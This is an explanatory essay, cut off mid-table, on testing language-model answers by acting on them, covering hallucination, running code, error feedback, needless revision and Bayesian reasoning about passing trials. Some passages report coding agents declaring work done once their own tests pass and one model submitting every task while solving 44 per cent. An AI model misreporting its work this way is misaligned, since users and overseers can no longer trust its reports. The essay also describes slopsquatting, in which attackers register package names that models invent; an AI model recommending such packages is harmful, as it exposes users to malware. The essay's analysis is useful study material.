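# Checking language-model answers by putting them to use, and what to do when they cannot be used

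## What it means to check a model's answer by using it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a request. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one, and people ask them for code, repair advice, recipes, history and much else. Some of the answers are wrong, and users often find this out only when they act on them and the code crashes or the repair changes nothing. Checking by use means acting on an answer in order to test it, and taking what happens as evidence about whether the answer was right. The method works far better for some answers than for others, as three invented examples from one user's conversations illustrate.

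In the first conversation, the user has 1,200 photographs with names like IMG_0412.jpg and wants to rename each one with the date and time it was taken. The model writes a script, a short Python program of about fifteen lines. If the script contains a command that does not exist, it stops with an error message within a second, and the user notices. But the user could miss a fault that causes no error message. Suppose the script builds each name from the date, hour and minute. Two photographs taken in the same minute then get the same name, and on a Mac, Python's ordinary rename command replaces the first file with the second without warning. The user might discover the loss only months later, when looking for the missing picture, if at all.

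The second conversation is about a washing machine that has stopped with water in the drum. The model's answer is that debris has probably blocked the drain filter. Its instructions are to switch the machine off at the wall, put a shallow tray under the flap at the front, unscrew the filter, clean it, screw it back and run the drain programme. If the filter was not the problem, the water will most likely still be there afterwards, and the user will see it through the door.

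In the third, the user asks why a medieval port near their home town declined. The model answers that the harbour silted up in the fourteenth century, larger ships could no longer reach the quay, and the wool trade moved to a rival port along the coast. Suppose this is false, and the merchants left because of a change in customs duties, before the silt became a problem. The error would make no difference to the user's life. They would repeat the story at dinner and perhaps print it in a leaflet for a walking group, and the error would be discovered only if someone who knew the port's records read the leaflet.

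### Why the wording does not help

The philosopher Ethan Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, observes that language models state false things as confidently as true ones. They do this because of how developers build and grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, and both were wrong every time. An invention of this kind, stated as fact, is called a hallucination. The tests took place in May 2025, and the chatbots asked about the dissertation were not searching the web, so these particular mistakes show little on their own, but the explanation for hallucinations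 does not depend on them.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge body of existing text. It learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that any such model can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting, so where there is no pattern to learn, it does both badly. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong at the end of pretraining. The details of a minor port's trade could well be similar facts.

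The second part is how developers then test and train models. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings developers use in training also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training can reward a confident fabrication more than an admission of ignorance.

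*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they give an 80 per cent chance of being right are right about 80 per cent of the time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* instead reports that models systematically overestimate their chances. Even if models are well calibrated, the useful signal is a probability attached to a short answer, and the user who asked about the port has three fluent sentences about silt and ships with no probability attached to any of them.

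### The check as a cycle

Using an answer provides information that its wording cannot. The check has four steps, which the washing machine example illustrates. First, the answer implies an expectation, in this case that the drum should empty within a few minutes once the filter is clean. Second, the user acts on the answer by cleaning the filter and starting the drain programme. Third, the machine either empties or does not. Finally, somebody revises the answer. For example, the user may report that the filter was spotless and the water is still there, and the model may then suggest a blocked hose. The new answer implies a new expectation, and the cycle starts again.

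Programmers repeat this loop many times a day. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, calls running the code "a powerful form of fact checking for free", because an invented command produces an error at once and the user can paste the error back into the conversation. Some systems run and revise the code without a user's help. A model that only rereads its own answer (self-correction without feedback) skips the two middle steps and gets no new information.

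The first step, deciding what result to expect, deserves more care than it usually gets. A user who expects only that "the photographs will have sensible names" will accept almost any tidy folder. If the expectation is "1,200 files before, 1,200 files after, each name matching the date and time in the photograph", the user can learn much more from the same run, but has to count the files and open a few of them.

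The cycle can catch a false answer only if someone acts on it, the result can be observed, a false answer leads to a different result from a true one, and the result arrives in time to matter. The three answers meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Renaming script | Washing machine | Medieval port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on the answer | Yes, by running it | Yes, by cleaning the filter | Only by repeating it |
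| The result is open to observation | New names are in plain view; missing files are not | Yes, through the door | Listeners may react |
| A false answer would change the result | Yes for an invented command; for clashing names, only if two photographs share a minute | Usually | No |
| The result arrives in time to matter | A crash comes in a second; a missing picture may come to light after the user has wiped the camera's memory card | Within minutes | There is nothing to wait for |

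The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because a person can act on an answer, watch the result closely and still learn nothing about whether the answer was true. The walking group's leaflet might draw a large and happy crowd, but it would have drawn the same crowd with the story about customs duties in it. The script meets the conditions for one fault and largely misses them for another, so whether code can be checked by use depends on which error one is worried about.

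People do skip the first condition, even though it sounds trivial. Willison reports that over his whole career he has regretted almost every time he assumed code worked when nobody had run it. Typical cases were a rarely used branch of the program and an error message that nobody expected to see.

### Learning by doing and learning by using

Economists studied what manufacturers learn from practice long before there were language models. *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) treated experience in production as a source of economic growth. According to *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* (Geanakoplos), Arrow drew on psychological theories of learning and on a 1936 finding by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type falls in proportion to N^(−1/3). Every doubling of the number built thus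 cuts the hours per airframe by about a fifth. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina) reports that the five B-17 bombers Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and that by August 1944 the figure was 15,316. It is hard to tell how much of this fall came from what Boeing learned and how much from scale, because monthly output was also rising for most of that time, up to a peak in March 1944.

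In *Inside the Black Box*, Nathan Rosenberg (1982) used the term "learning by using" for what people discover about a product only after it leaves the factory. Metal fatigue in aircraft, for example, shows up only after extensive use. Rosenberg thought that telephone equipment has to work within such a complex system that engineers can hardly design it in a laboratory to perform flawlessly once installed. When Bell Laboratories introduced electronic telephone switching, its staff found they had underestimated how hard it was to program the machines for everything callers might do, and only real traffic exposed the remaining faults.

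A small study of two factory machines shows why use is good at exposing faults. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examined machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own plants. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Users had met 27 problems serious enough to repair, and 22 of them had surprised both users and developers. The component placer, for example, used a camera to find metal patterns on the board. It worked in the laboratory on sample boards from the plant, but sometimes failed in the factory. The samples were all green, while some of the factory boards were light yellow, and the camera could not make out the pattern against yellow.

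Everyone in the plant knew that boards varied in colour, but nobody had mentioned it because nobody knew it mattered. In 15 of the 22 surprises, the relevant information already existed when the engineers designed the machine, and in 10 of those the designers had it. But they had no reason to pick that fact out from thousands of others until the machine stopped working. According to von Hippel and Tyre, the special contribution of use is that it produces an obvious symptom, which people can then trace to its cause. The study counted only problems that users had noticed and engineers had diagnosed, so it cannot show how many faults in the same two machines never produced a symptom.

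Learning by using fits a model's output better than learning by doing, because the user did not make the script and cannot inspect the process that produced it. Any faults will appear in use, if they appear at all. Reading the fifteen lines could in principle reveal the problem with clashing names, but the reader would have to think of photographs taken in the same minute, much as the engineers would have had to think of yellow boards. Learning by doing describes how people get better at working with models, which is useful but does not establish whether a particular script is right. Willison, for example, was still learning new tricks almost every day after more than two years of writing code with models.

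The comparison with aircraft and telephone exchanges is imperfect. The maker tests an aircraft or a telephone exchange before it reaches users, and many customers then use much the same design. The model has just written the renaming script for one person, and quite possibly nobody has run it before. In *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion*, Mukoyama models a producer who learns from users' experience and builds better machines. In an ordinary chat, a correction usually improves only that user's script, and the next person to ask may get the same fault.

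### Trials and their results

A trial consists of acting on a model's output and observing what happens. Running the script on ten photographs is a trial, and so is cleaning the filter and starting the drain programme, but reading the script through is not. A trial passes if what the user hoped for happens, such as the drum emptying, and fails if it does not.

Neither result settles whether the output was correct. A false pass is a wrong output that passes its trial. Say the user tries the script on ten photographs from ten different days, and all ten get the right names. The script is still wrong because it destroys files when two photographs were taken in the same minute, and the sample contained no such pair. A false fail is a correct output that fails because the trial was faulty. Suppose debris was blocking the washing machine's filter, as the model said, and the user cleaned it but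 bent the drain hose flat while pushing the machine back against the wall. The water stays in the drum, so the user wrongly concludes that the advice was bad.

A silent error produces a normal-looking result and no warning. When the user runs the script on the whole collection, it finishes without an error message and leaves a folder of 1,131 neatly dated photographs. A user who only glances at the names will record a false pass, while one who counts the files will record a fail. Whether a silent error leads to a false pass therefore depends partly on what the user checks.

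External feedback is information about an output that comes from outside the model. Python's error message, the water level in the drum and the count of 1,131 files are all examples. External feedback exists for the port too. An old customs account might show that the wool trade left decades before the harbour silted up, but someone would have to find it, because repeating the model's answer won't provide that evidence.

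## Running an output and returning the errors to the model

Code is the easiest kind of answer to check by use, because running it often takes seconds and a failure usually produces an error message. In March 2025 Willison made this point in response to programmers who had given up on models after one invented a function or a software library. He argued that these are the least harmful hallucinations a model can produce, because running the code exposes them. He worried more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, which he said happens all the time. Prose can't be run, so a reader can catch an invented fact only by doubting it and looking it up.

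Running a program can miss a call to a function that doesn't exist, because Python reports the missing function only when the program reaches the line that calls it. If the renaming script calls an invented function only for photographs with no recorded date, a run on ten dated photographs will pass.

Chris Krycho (2025), in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, replied a week later that Willison's argument supports the disappointed programmers. Whether a function exists is about the most basic thing to get right, and software can check it without running the program. Krycho concludes that a tool that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so programmers are right to lose confidence at the first invented function.

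Willison and Krycho both expect generated code to contain hidden errors, which they consider more dangerous than visible ones. They disagree about how a programmer should respond to a visible error. Willison treats it as a small obstacle and recommends trying another model, pasting in a few dozen lines of example code for an unfamiliar library, choosing established libraries, and above all testing the result by hand. Krycho recommends assuming that any generated code may contain errors, from obvious ones to ones that break a running service at the worst moment. He leaves open whether models are useful to professionals, and he trusts code review less than Willison does.

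Krycho's inference seems sound, but it is now harder to use because many users no longer see the crashes. A coding agent, in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself, will often fix the error before reporting back. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten such agents 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real open-source projects. On average the agents completed 95 per cent of requests given one at a time, but only 51 per cent of the chains. They typically declared a request done once their own tests passed, and their later work then built on unnoticed mistakes, so a user who relied on visible errors would have had little warning.

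### Invented packages that install

Willison counts invented libraries among the errors that running code exposes, but this holds only if nobody has registered the invented name. Programmers install most libraries as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model makes up a package name, the install command normally fails. But anyone can publish a package, and if someone has registered the made-up name, the command succeeds and downloads a stranger's code, which may be malicious. This false pass is worse than a crash. Registering such names is called slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

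In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages mentioned in the answers did not exist. A 2024 study using the same prompts found averages of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones, so the open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones. None of the five did better than the best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59 per cent.

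Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so asking a second model whether a package is the right one is not an independent check.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a much worse figure for small models that run on a user's own computer: half of the package names they hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. It counts packages that exist but are not sensible to install, whereas Churilov does not count a name as invented if a package already had it when the model wrote its answer. Under either definition, the fact that a package exists and installs is very little evidence that it is the right one, so the user needs to check the name against the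 library's own documentation before running the install command.

### Rereading compared with outside information

Asking a model "are you sure?" instead of returning an error is self-correction without feedback. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) summarises a 2023 report by Huang and colleagues that this did not reliably improve models' reasoning. It could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Those models are long out of date, so the result now matters mainly as the start of a line of research.

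Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for the cause by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the model's own answer said so. Fourteen open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering, often corrected the user and left their own text alone. Tsui measures the gap as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's text) / (accuracy when it is in the user's text).

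The average gap between models' correction of errors in a user's text and of the same errors in their own was 64.5 per cent. A model with that gap that corrected 80 out of 100 errors in a user's text would correct only about 28 of them in its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 41.4 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3 per cent of the gap on average, which shows that the models had the ability to correct themselves. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Examples written by reasoning models contain many such corrections, so newer models may well be better at this.

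Pasting a model's answer into a new chat and saying a friend wrote it may miss most of the errors. Tsui's planted errors were ones the models could recognise. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, even when those errors were presented as someone else's.

The evidence on current models is mixed. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to judge short Python and Java programs against a written requirement without running them. The models accepted only about 1 per cent of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7 per cent of the correct ones, the latter figure calculated after Farrag corrected mistakes in the benchmark's labels. When they rejected a buggy program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the tests 93.1 per cent of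 the time. Cuadron and Gupta had their ten models review agents' changes to real projects, and the models were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The Claude models were among those that accepted most of the wrong work, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct work.

The most likely explanation is that the errors differed. Farrag's programs were short, and most had a planted fault that a careful reader could spot. In the other study, an agent that could run the code and write tests had already missed the faults, many of which broke a distant part of the project. A user's renaming script is closer in length to Farrag's programs, but the clash between two photographs taken in the same minute is the subtler kind of fault, because every line does what it appears to do.

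Models can also learn to replace some of the outside information with their own predictions. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes models trained to predict what their code would do when run. When one model revised its code using these predictions, its pass rate rose from 57.8 to 63.2 per cent. Two models without this training did not improve with the same procedure, apparently because they predicted the output badly and ignored the feedback.

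The results of running an output help even the strongest models. In the chains of 20 requests, telling the agent only that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair its work, raised average completion from 51 to 59 per cent. The agent had not established for itself that the work had failed. A model's own verdict can differ widely from an external one. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one model submitted work in every trial on a set of 50 tasks, but an outside check found that it had solved 44 per cent.

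### Which part of an error report helps

A user who returns an error usually sends the failed code, some facts about the failure and a request to try again. İşcan (2026) separated these parts in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, using three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The study covered 290 cases in which all eight of a model's attempts at a short Python exercise had failed the exercise's public tests. The model then got four new attempts under each condition, and a case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the public tests and a further set of tests that the model never saw.

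The facts were up to six tests that the code had failed, written as inputs and outputs. İşcan also used a placebo to find out whether extra text of any kind would help. The placebo was a list of general remarks about requirements, with the same layout and number of bullet points.

| What the model saw before its four new attempts | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The exercise alone (fresh attempts) | 26 |
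| The exercise and an instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| The exercise and the failed tests | 15 |
| The exercise, the failed code, the instruction and the failed tests | 26 |
| The exercise, the failed code, the instruction and placebo text | 11 |
| The exercise, the failed code and the instruction | 8 |

Models did worst when they were shown their failed code without any facts about the failure, solving only 8 cases. Adding the failed tests raised the total to 26, compared with only 11 for the placebo, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the facts themselves. But the models also solved 26 cases when they saw nothing of the failure, which means the test results only made up for the harm done by showing the failed code.

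Although the two methods tied, they solved mostly different cases. Both solved 6, and each solved 20 that the other did not. It is unclear why the failed code did harm. The model may have stuck too closely to its old solution, but the code also made the average prompt about three times as long, and İşcan did not separate these effects. In a second sample of 60 cases, the facts did slightly worse than the placebo.

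In follow-up tests to İşcan's experiment, the most promising kinds of feedback did no better than a placebo when an earlier attempt had passed at least a third of the public tests. The initial data had given some evidence that error reports help more with such near misses, since code plus facts beat fresh attempts there by 10 cases.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers one reason why showing a model its failed attempt can hurt. When an agent uses a tool, the model writes a short command, or call, such as one to find a contact by name. Other software runs the call, then adds the call and any error message to the transcript from which the model continues. Gumaan measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to repeat a failed call, out of four candidates that also included the right call and two other wrong ones. Adding the failure to the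 transcript raised the failed call's probability from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan kept the failed call in the transcript and replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and Gumaan attributes 83 per cent of it to the call's text. The models could sometimes use the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was much stronger. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

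Gumaan also found that deleting the failure and trying again produced the most repetition. The apparent conflict with İşcan's result comes from how the models chose their words. Gumaan's agents always took the most probable next word, so the same transcript led to the same mistake. İşcan's models chose partly at random, as chat systems generally do, so a fresh attempt could turn out differently.

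Both studies used models far smaller than those behind the main chat systems. Gumaan found a weaker effect in the larger model of each family. If a line through the results is extended, the effect reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate, because leaving out one model moves it to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which model is left out.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) shows why repetition by a stronger model is hard to interpret. Its tools failed at random 15 per cent of the time, so repeating an action was often sensible. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually did so in about 59 per cent of cases, while a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, never retried immediately. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell a random tool failure from its own mistake. It provides little evidence about whether seeing the text of a failed call makes a large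 model more likely to copy it.

Cuadron and Gupta ran the closest test of error reports on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. When told only that verification had failed, in the same conversation as the mistake, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 each repaired about 30 per cent of their failures. The models repaired about 46 per cent when the message also named the failing tests. Repeating the basic message after every failed repair, for up to eight rounds, raised the repair rates to 54 and 59 per cent, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points.

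A separate test put the message into a new conversation, with the faulty code still in place. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8 per cent of its failures after the bare message and 44.5 per cent when told which tests had failed. Four rounds of the bare message repaired only 28.8 per cent, fewer than one message that identified the failed tests.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried starting a new conversation without mentioning the failure, but it did not help. This result is compatible with İşcan's, because the agent inherited the broken code and had to work on the next request, whereas İşcan's models restarted the failed exercise from nothing. It is therefore still unclear whether a frontier model does better with a good error report or by starting over. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, mentions a study from the same year in which repair needed less generated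 text than fresh attempts, but the two methods were run with different randomness settings.

When a physical action fails, it is also hard to tell which part of the feedback matters. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that write programs for robots. After a failure, the model received guidance and wrote a new program, which worked better than retrying without guidance. But guidance from a different failed run helped about as much as guidance that matched the failure, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from advice about the task that the model could have been given from the start. Each retry also began with the scene restored to its original state, whereas someone repairing a washing machine has to start a second attempt from whatever state the first one left it in.

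### Damage from needless revision

Revision can break a correct answer as well as repair a wrong one. Gao and colleagues made a model with 7 billion parameters revise its solutions to 30 short exercises three times, whether or not they needed it. When the model received current test results, 82.0 per cent of its programs were correct after one revision and 67.3 per cent after two, although 84.7 per cent had been correct at some point by then. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found the same problem with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In one set-up, a third round of forced revision broke 22 more programs than it fixed. When revision stopped as soon as a program passed, extra rounds raised the number of solved problems.

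Gao and colleagues give a simple rule for when another revision does more harm than good. Let *q* be the probability that the current answer is correct, *α* the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer and *β* the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected change in the probability of being correct is

(1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*,

which is negative when *q* is greater than *α*/(*α* + *β*). Suppose a model repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and breaks 5 per cent of correct ones. The threshold is then 0.30/0.35, or about 86 per cent. A user who is 95 per cent sure that the script is right should leave it alone, even though the model is six times as likely to repair a wrong script as to break a right one.

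Telling a model about a nonexistent fault can lead to the same damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested agents by accusing them of errors in correct work. Farrag, who cites this research, reports that agents damaged correct work in six kinds of task, including coding. In Farrag's own test, reviewers that rejected a correct program often proposed a change to it, and 17.5 per cent of those changes failed the tests or did not run.

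Strong models seem less likely to break correct work after an occasional false alarm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random in a continuing conversation, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra broke it less than 2 per cent of the time. In new conversations, the models tested broke something more often, in 3.5 to 11.4 per cent of cases when one correct result in ten drew a false alarm. An agent in a new conversation has to relearn how the code works before changing it, which presumably gives it more chances to make mistakes.

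Error reports also go out of date. In a second experiment by Gao and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters received correct programs with error reports from earlier, faulty versions. It broke 34 of 135 programs, compared with 4 when the reports were about the current version. One program was meant to shift letters by 4 places but had shifted them by 12. After the model corrected this, it received an old report and changed the number back to 12. A user can easily cause this by pasting an old error message.

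Open-ended requests to "improve" working code may also introduce faults that ordinary runs don't reveal. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o revised ten secure programs, and critical security weaknesses rose by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

### What to return, when to start afresh and when to stop

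The evidence supports a fairly simple routine, although the limits on the number of attempts below are a matter of judgement.

1. Keep a copy of whatever the output will change, and decide what would count as a pass. For the renaming script, this means working on a copy of the 1,200 photographs and expecting 1,200 files at the end. Save each version of the script under its own name, because a pass belongs only to the version that produced it.

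2. If the trial fails, return the facts. "It doesn't work" leaves the model to guess. "There were 1,200 files and now there are 1,131; two photographs taken at 14:07 on 3 May have become one" gives it a definite failure to explain. For an ordinary crash, paste the whole error message from the latest run. For the washing machine, describe what happened: the filter was clean, the pump hums and the water level has not moved.

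3. Report a fault only after observing one. If the user merely feels uneasy, a further trial is more useful than telling the model that it has made a mistake. Opening the twenty photographs most likely to cause trouble would be a good start.

4. After two or three failed repairs of the same fault, or as soon as an old error returns, open a new conversation and leave the failed code out. State the original request again, adding any requirement that was missing from it, such as "no two files may end up with the same name". A long list of failed tests may not be worth including: İşcan's small models did better with the exercise alone. If the code is too large to discard, go back to the last version that passed and describe the failure in words.

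5. Stop revising when the trial passes, and save that version. A new feature or a newly observed fault is a reason to begin another cycle, but a vague wish for better code is not.

6. Give up on the model's suggestions after a couple of fresh starts have failed, and consult the documentation or someone who knows the subject. Stop earlier if each attempt costs money or could make matters worse. Running a script on copied photographs a fifth time is harmless, but taking the washing machine further apart may not be.

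## Calculating how much a working result shows

A user who stops revising once a trial passes is treating the pass as evidence that the answer is right. The user usually reasons roughly that if the answer is right, it will work, and it does work, so it is right. This argument is invalid because a wrong answer can work too. For example, a washing machine may drain after the user cleans the filter even though the filter was not blocked, perhaps because switching the machine off at the wall cleared an electronic fault. The corresponding argument from failure is valid. If a right answer will work and this one does not, then this one is not right.

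### Why a fail seems to show more than a pass

The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that experience can never verify a universal statement, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. "This script gives every photograph the right name" is a universal statement, so even a thousand correct names do not prove it, while one wrong name disproves it.

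In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a university computer that multiplied pairs of 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could try only a tiny sample, which might miss a whole class of critical cases.

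Hillel Wayne points out exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a program accepts only a few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A tester can also sort the inputs into classes, prove that a program that handles one member of a class correctly will handle the rest, and then test one member of each. The second method requires knowing how the program works. A user who sees only the finished names has no reason to test photographs taken in the same minute separately, because they don't know that the renaming script builds names from the date, hour and minute.

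In practice a fail is less conclusive than the logic suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued, in a passage Gillies quotes in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own, only together with a whole group of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, W. V. O. Quine later extended such arguments to all claims to knowledge. The washing-machine trial failed in this way, because of a bent drain hose rather than bad advice.

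People can easily blame a model for a fault in the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that researchers found in their own test suite for coding agents, most of which caused the suite to reject correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model.

### The formula

A pass or a fail should still change the user's confidence in an output, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a pass it needs three numbers:

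- *c*, the prior: the chance that the output is right before anyone tries it
- *t*, the true-pass rate: the chance that a right output passes the trial
- *f*, the false-pass rate: the chance that a wrong output passes it

The chance that a passing output is right is then

*ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

With *c* = 0.6, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, 600 of 1,000 outputs are right, and 570 of those pass. So do 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 88 per cent of the 650 passes are right. If a stricter trial lowers *f* to 0.02 without changing *t*, only 8 wrong outputs pass, and about 99 per cent of the 578 passes are right.

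Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter.

| Prior *c* | True-pass rate *t* | False-pass rate *f* | Chance that a passing output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 54% |

Ensuring that the trial passes every right output changes almost nothing, while halving the rate at which wrong outputs pass removes nearly half of the remaining doubt. The prior probability that the output is right also matters. Passing the same trial leaves a user 88 per cent sure of a routine script but barely more than 50 per cent sure of an output for a task that the model usually gets wrong.

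The formula is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by *t*/*f*. In the first example, the odds start at 3 to 2, and the pass multiplies them by 4.75, to about 7 to 1. When *t* and *f* are equal, the multiplier is 1, so the pass is no evidence either way. A large crowd for the walking group's leaflet would be a pass of this kind.

We can use the same count to quantify Duhem's problem. In the first example, 350 outputs fail and 30 of them are right, so a failed output still has about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Now suppose the trial is a repair by a beginner who botches three in ten of the right answers, so that *t* is 0.7. Then 500 outputs fail, and 180 of them are right. A beginner who concludes from a failed repair that the advice was bad will be mistaken 36 per cent of the time.

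Someone with a broken washing machine will not know any of these numbers exactly. The false-pass rate is especially hard to guess because it is an average over all the ways an output could be wrong. Running the script on ten photographs will expose nearly every invented command but hardly any clashing names, so the test's false-pass rate depends on how common each fault is among the scripts that models write. Still, a rough guess is enough to show whether a pass is strong evidence that the output is right.

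### Severe tests

A successful trial is stronger evidence for an answer if a wrong answer would probably have failed it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo developed a similar idea, called severe testing, in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and the test would very probably have produced a worse result had the claim been false. Mayo does not assign probabilities to claims as the formula does, so her account has no *c*, but in both, a low false-pass rate makes a pass stronger evidence. Popper similarly held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that it might well have turned out false, and that researchers should agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

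Trials of the renaming script can look alike but differ greatly in severity. Suppose clashing names are the script's only fault, and the 69 photographs lost from the collection of 1,200 came from 69 separate pairs. The user tries the script on copies of some photographs and counts the files afterwards.

| Photographs in the trial | Chance that the faulty script passes |
|---|---|
| 10 picked at random | More than 99% |
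| 300 picked at random | About 1% |
| 2 chosen because they share a minute | 0% |

A sample of ten photographs almost never includes both members of a pair. With 300, the user can expect about four clashes. But two well-chosen photographs expose the fault every time, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how severe a test is.

Programmers can automate the search for test cases that reveal errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that looks for inputs on which competing programs give different outputs. In one example, such an input exposed a wrong program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests.

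Adding more tests of the same kind does much less. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied cases where a model writes tests from the same false premise as the programs it is checking. Using more than five tests to choose among 64 candidate programs produced only limited improvement, because the extra tests shared the mistake. If a user wrongly tells a model that no two photographs were taken in the same minute, the model may well write a faulty script and tests that the script passes.

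Extra checks help only if they catch errors that the earlier ones miss, and several models can miss the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly picked judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent. The ratio *t*/*f* therefore fell slightly, so acceptance by the majority was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than acceptance by a single judge. On graduate-level science questions, however, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

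The same reasoning applies when a user asks a model to find a flaw in an argument and the model finds none. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) puts it, a checker that fails to break a claim "only fails to refute it on the attempts made". How much that failure supports the claim depends on how often the same checker finds a flaw when there is one.

### Retrying until something passes

Many users, and most coding agents, keep trying until an output passes. This gets more tasks done, but it also changes how much a pass shows. Suppose there are 400 easy tasks, which the model gets right 60 per cent of the time, and 400 hard ones, which it gets right 5 per cent of the time. The trial is the same for both, with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, and attempts at each task are independent.

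| | Passing outputs | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, easy tasks | 260 | 228 | 32 | 88% |
| One attempt, hard tasks | 95 | 19 | 76 | 20% |
| One attempt, all tasks | 355 | 247 | 108 | 70% |
| Retry until pass, easy tasks | 400 | 351 | 49 | 88% |
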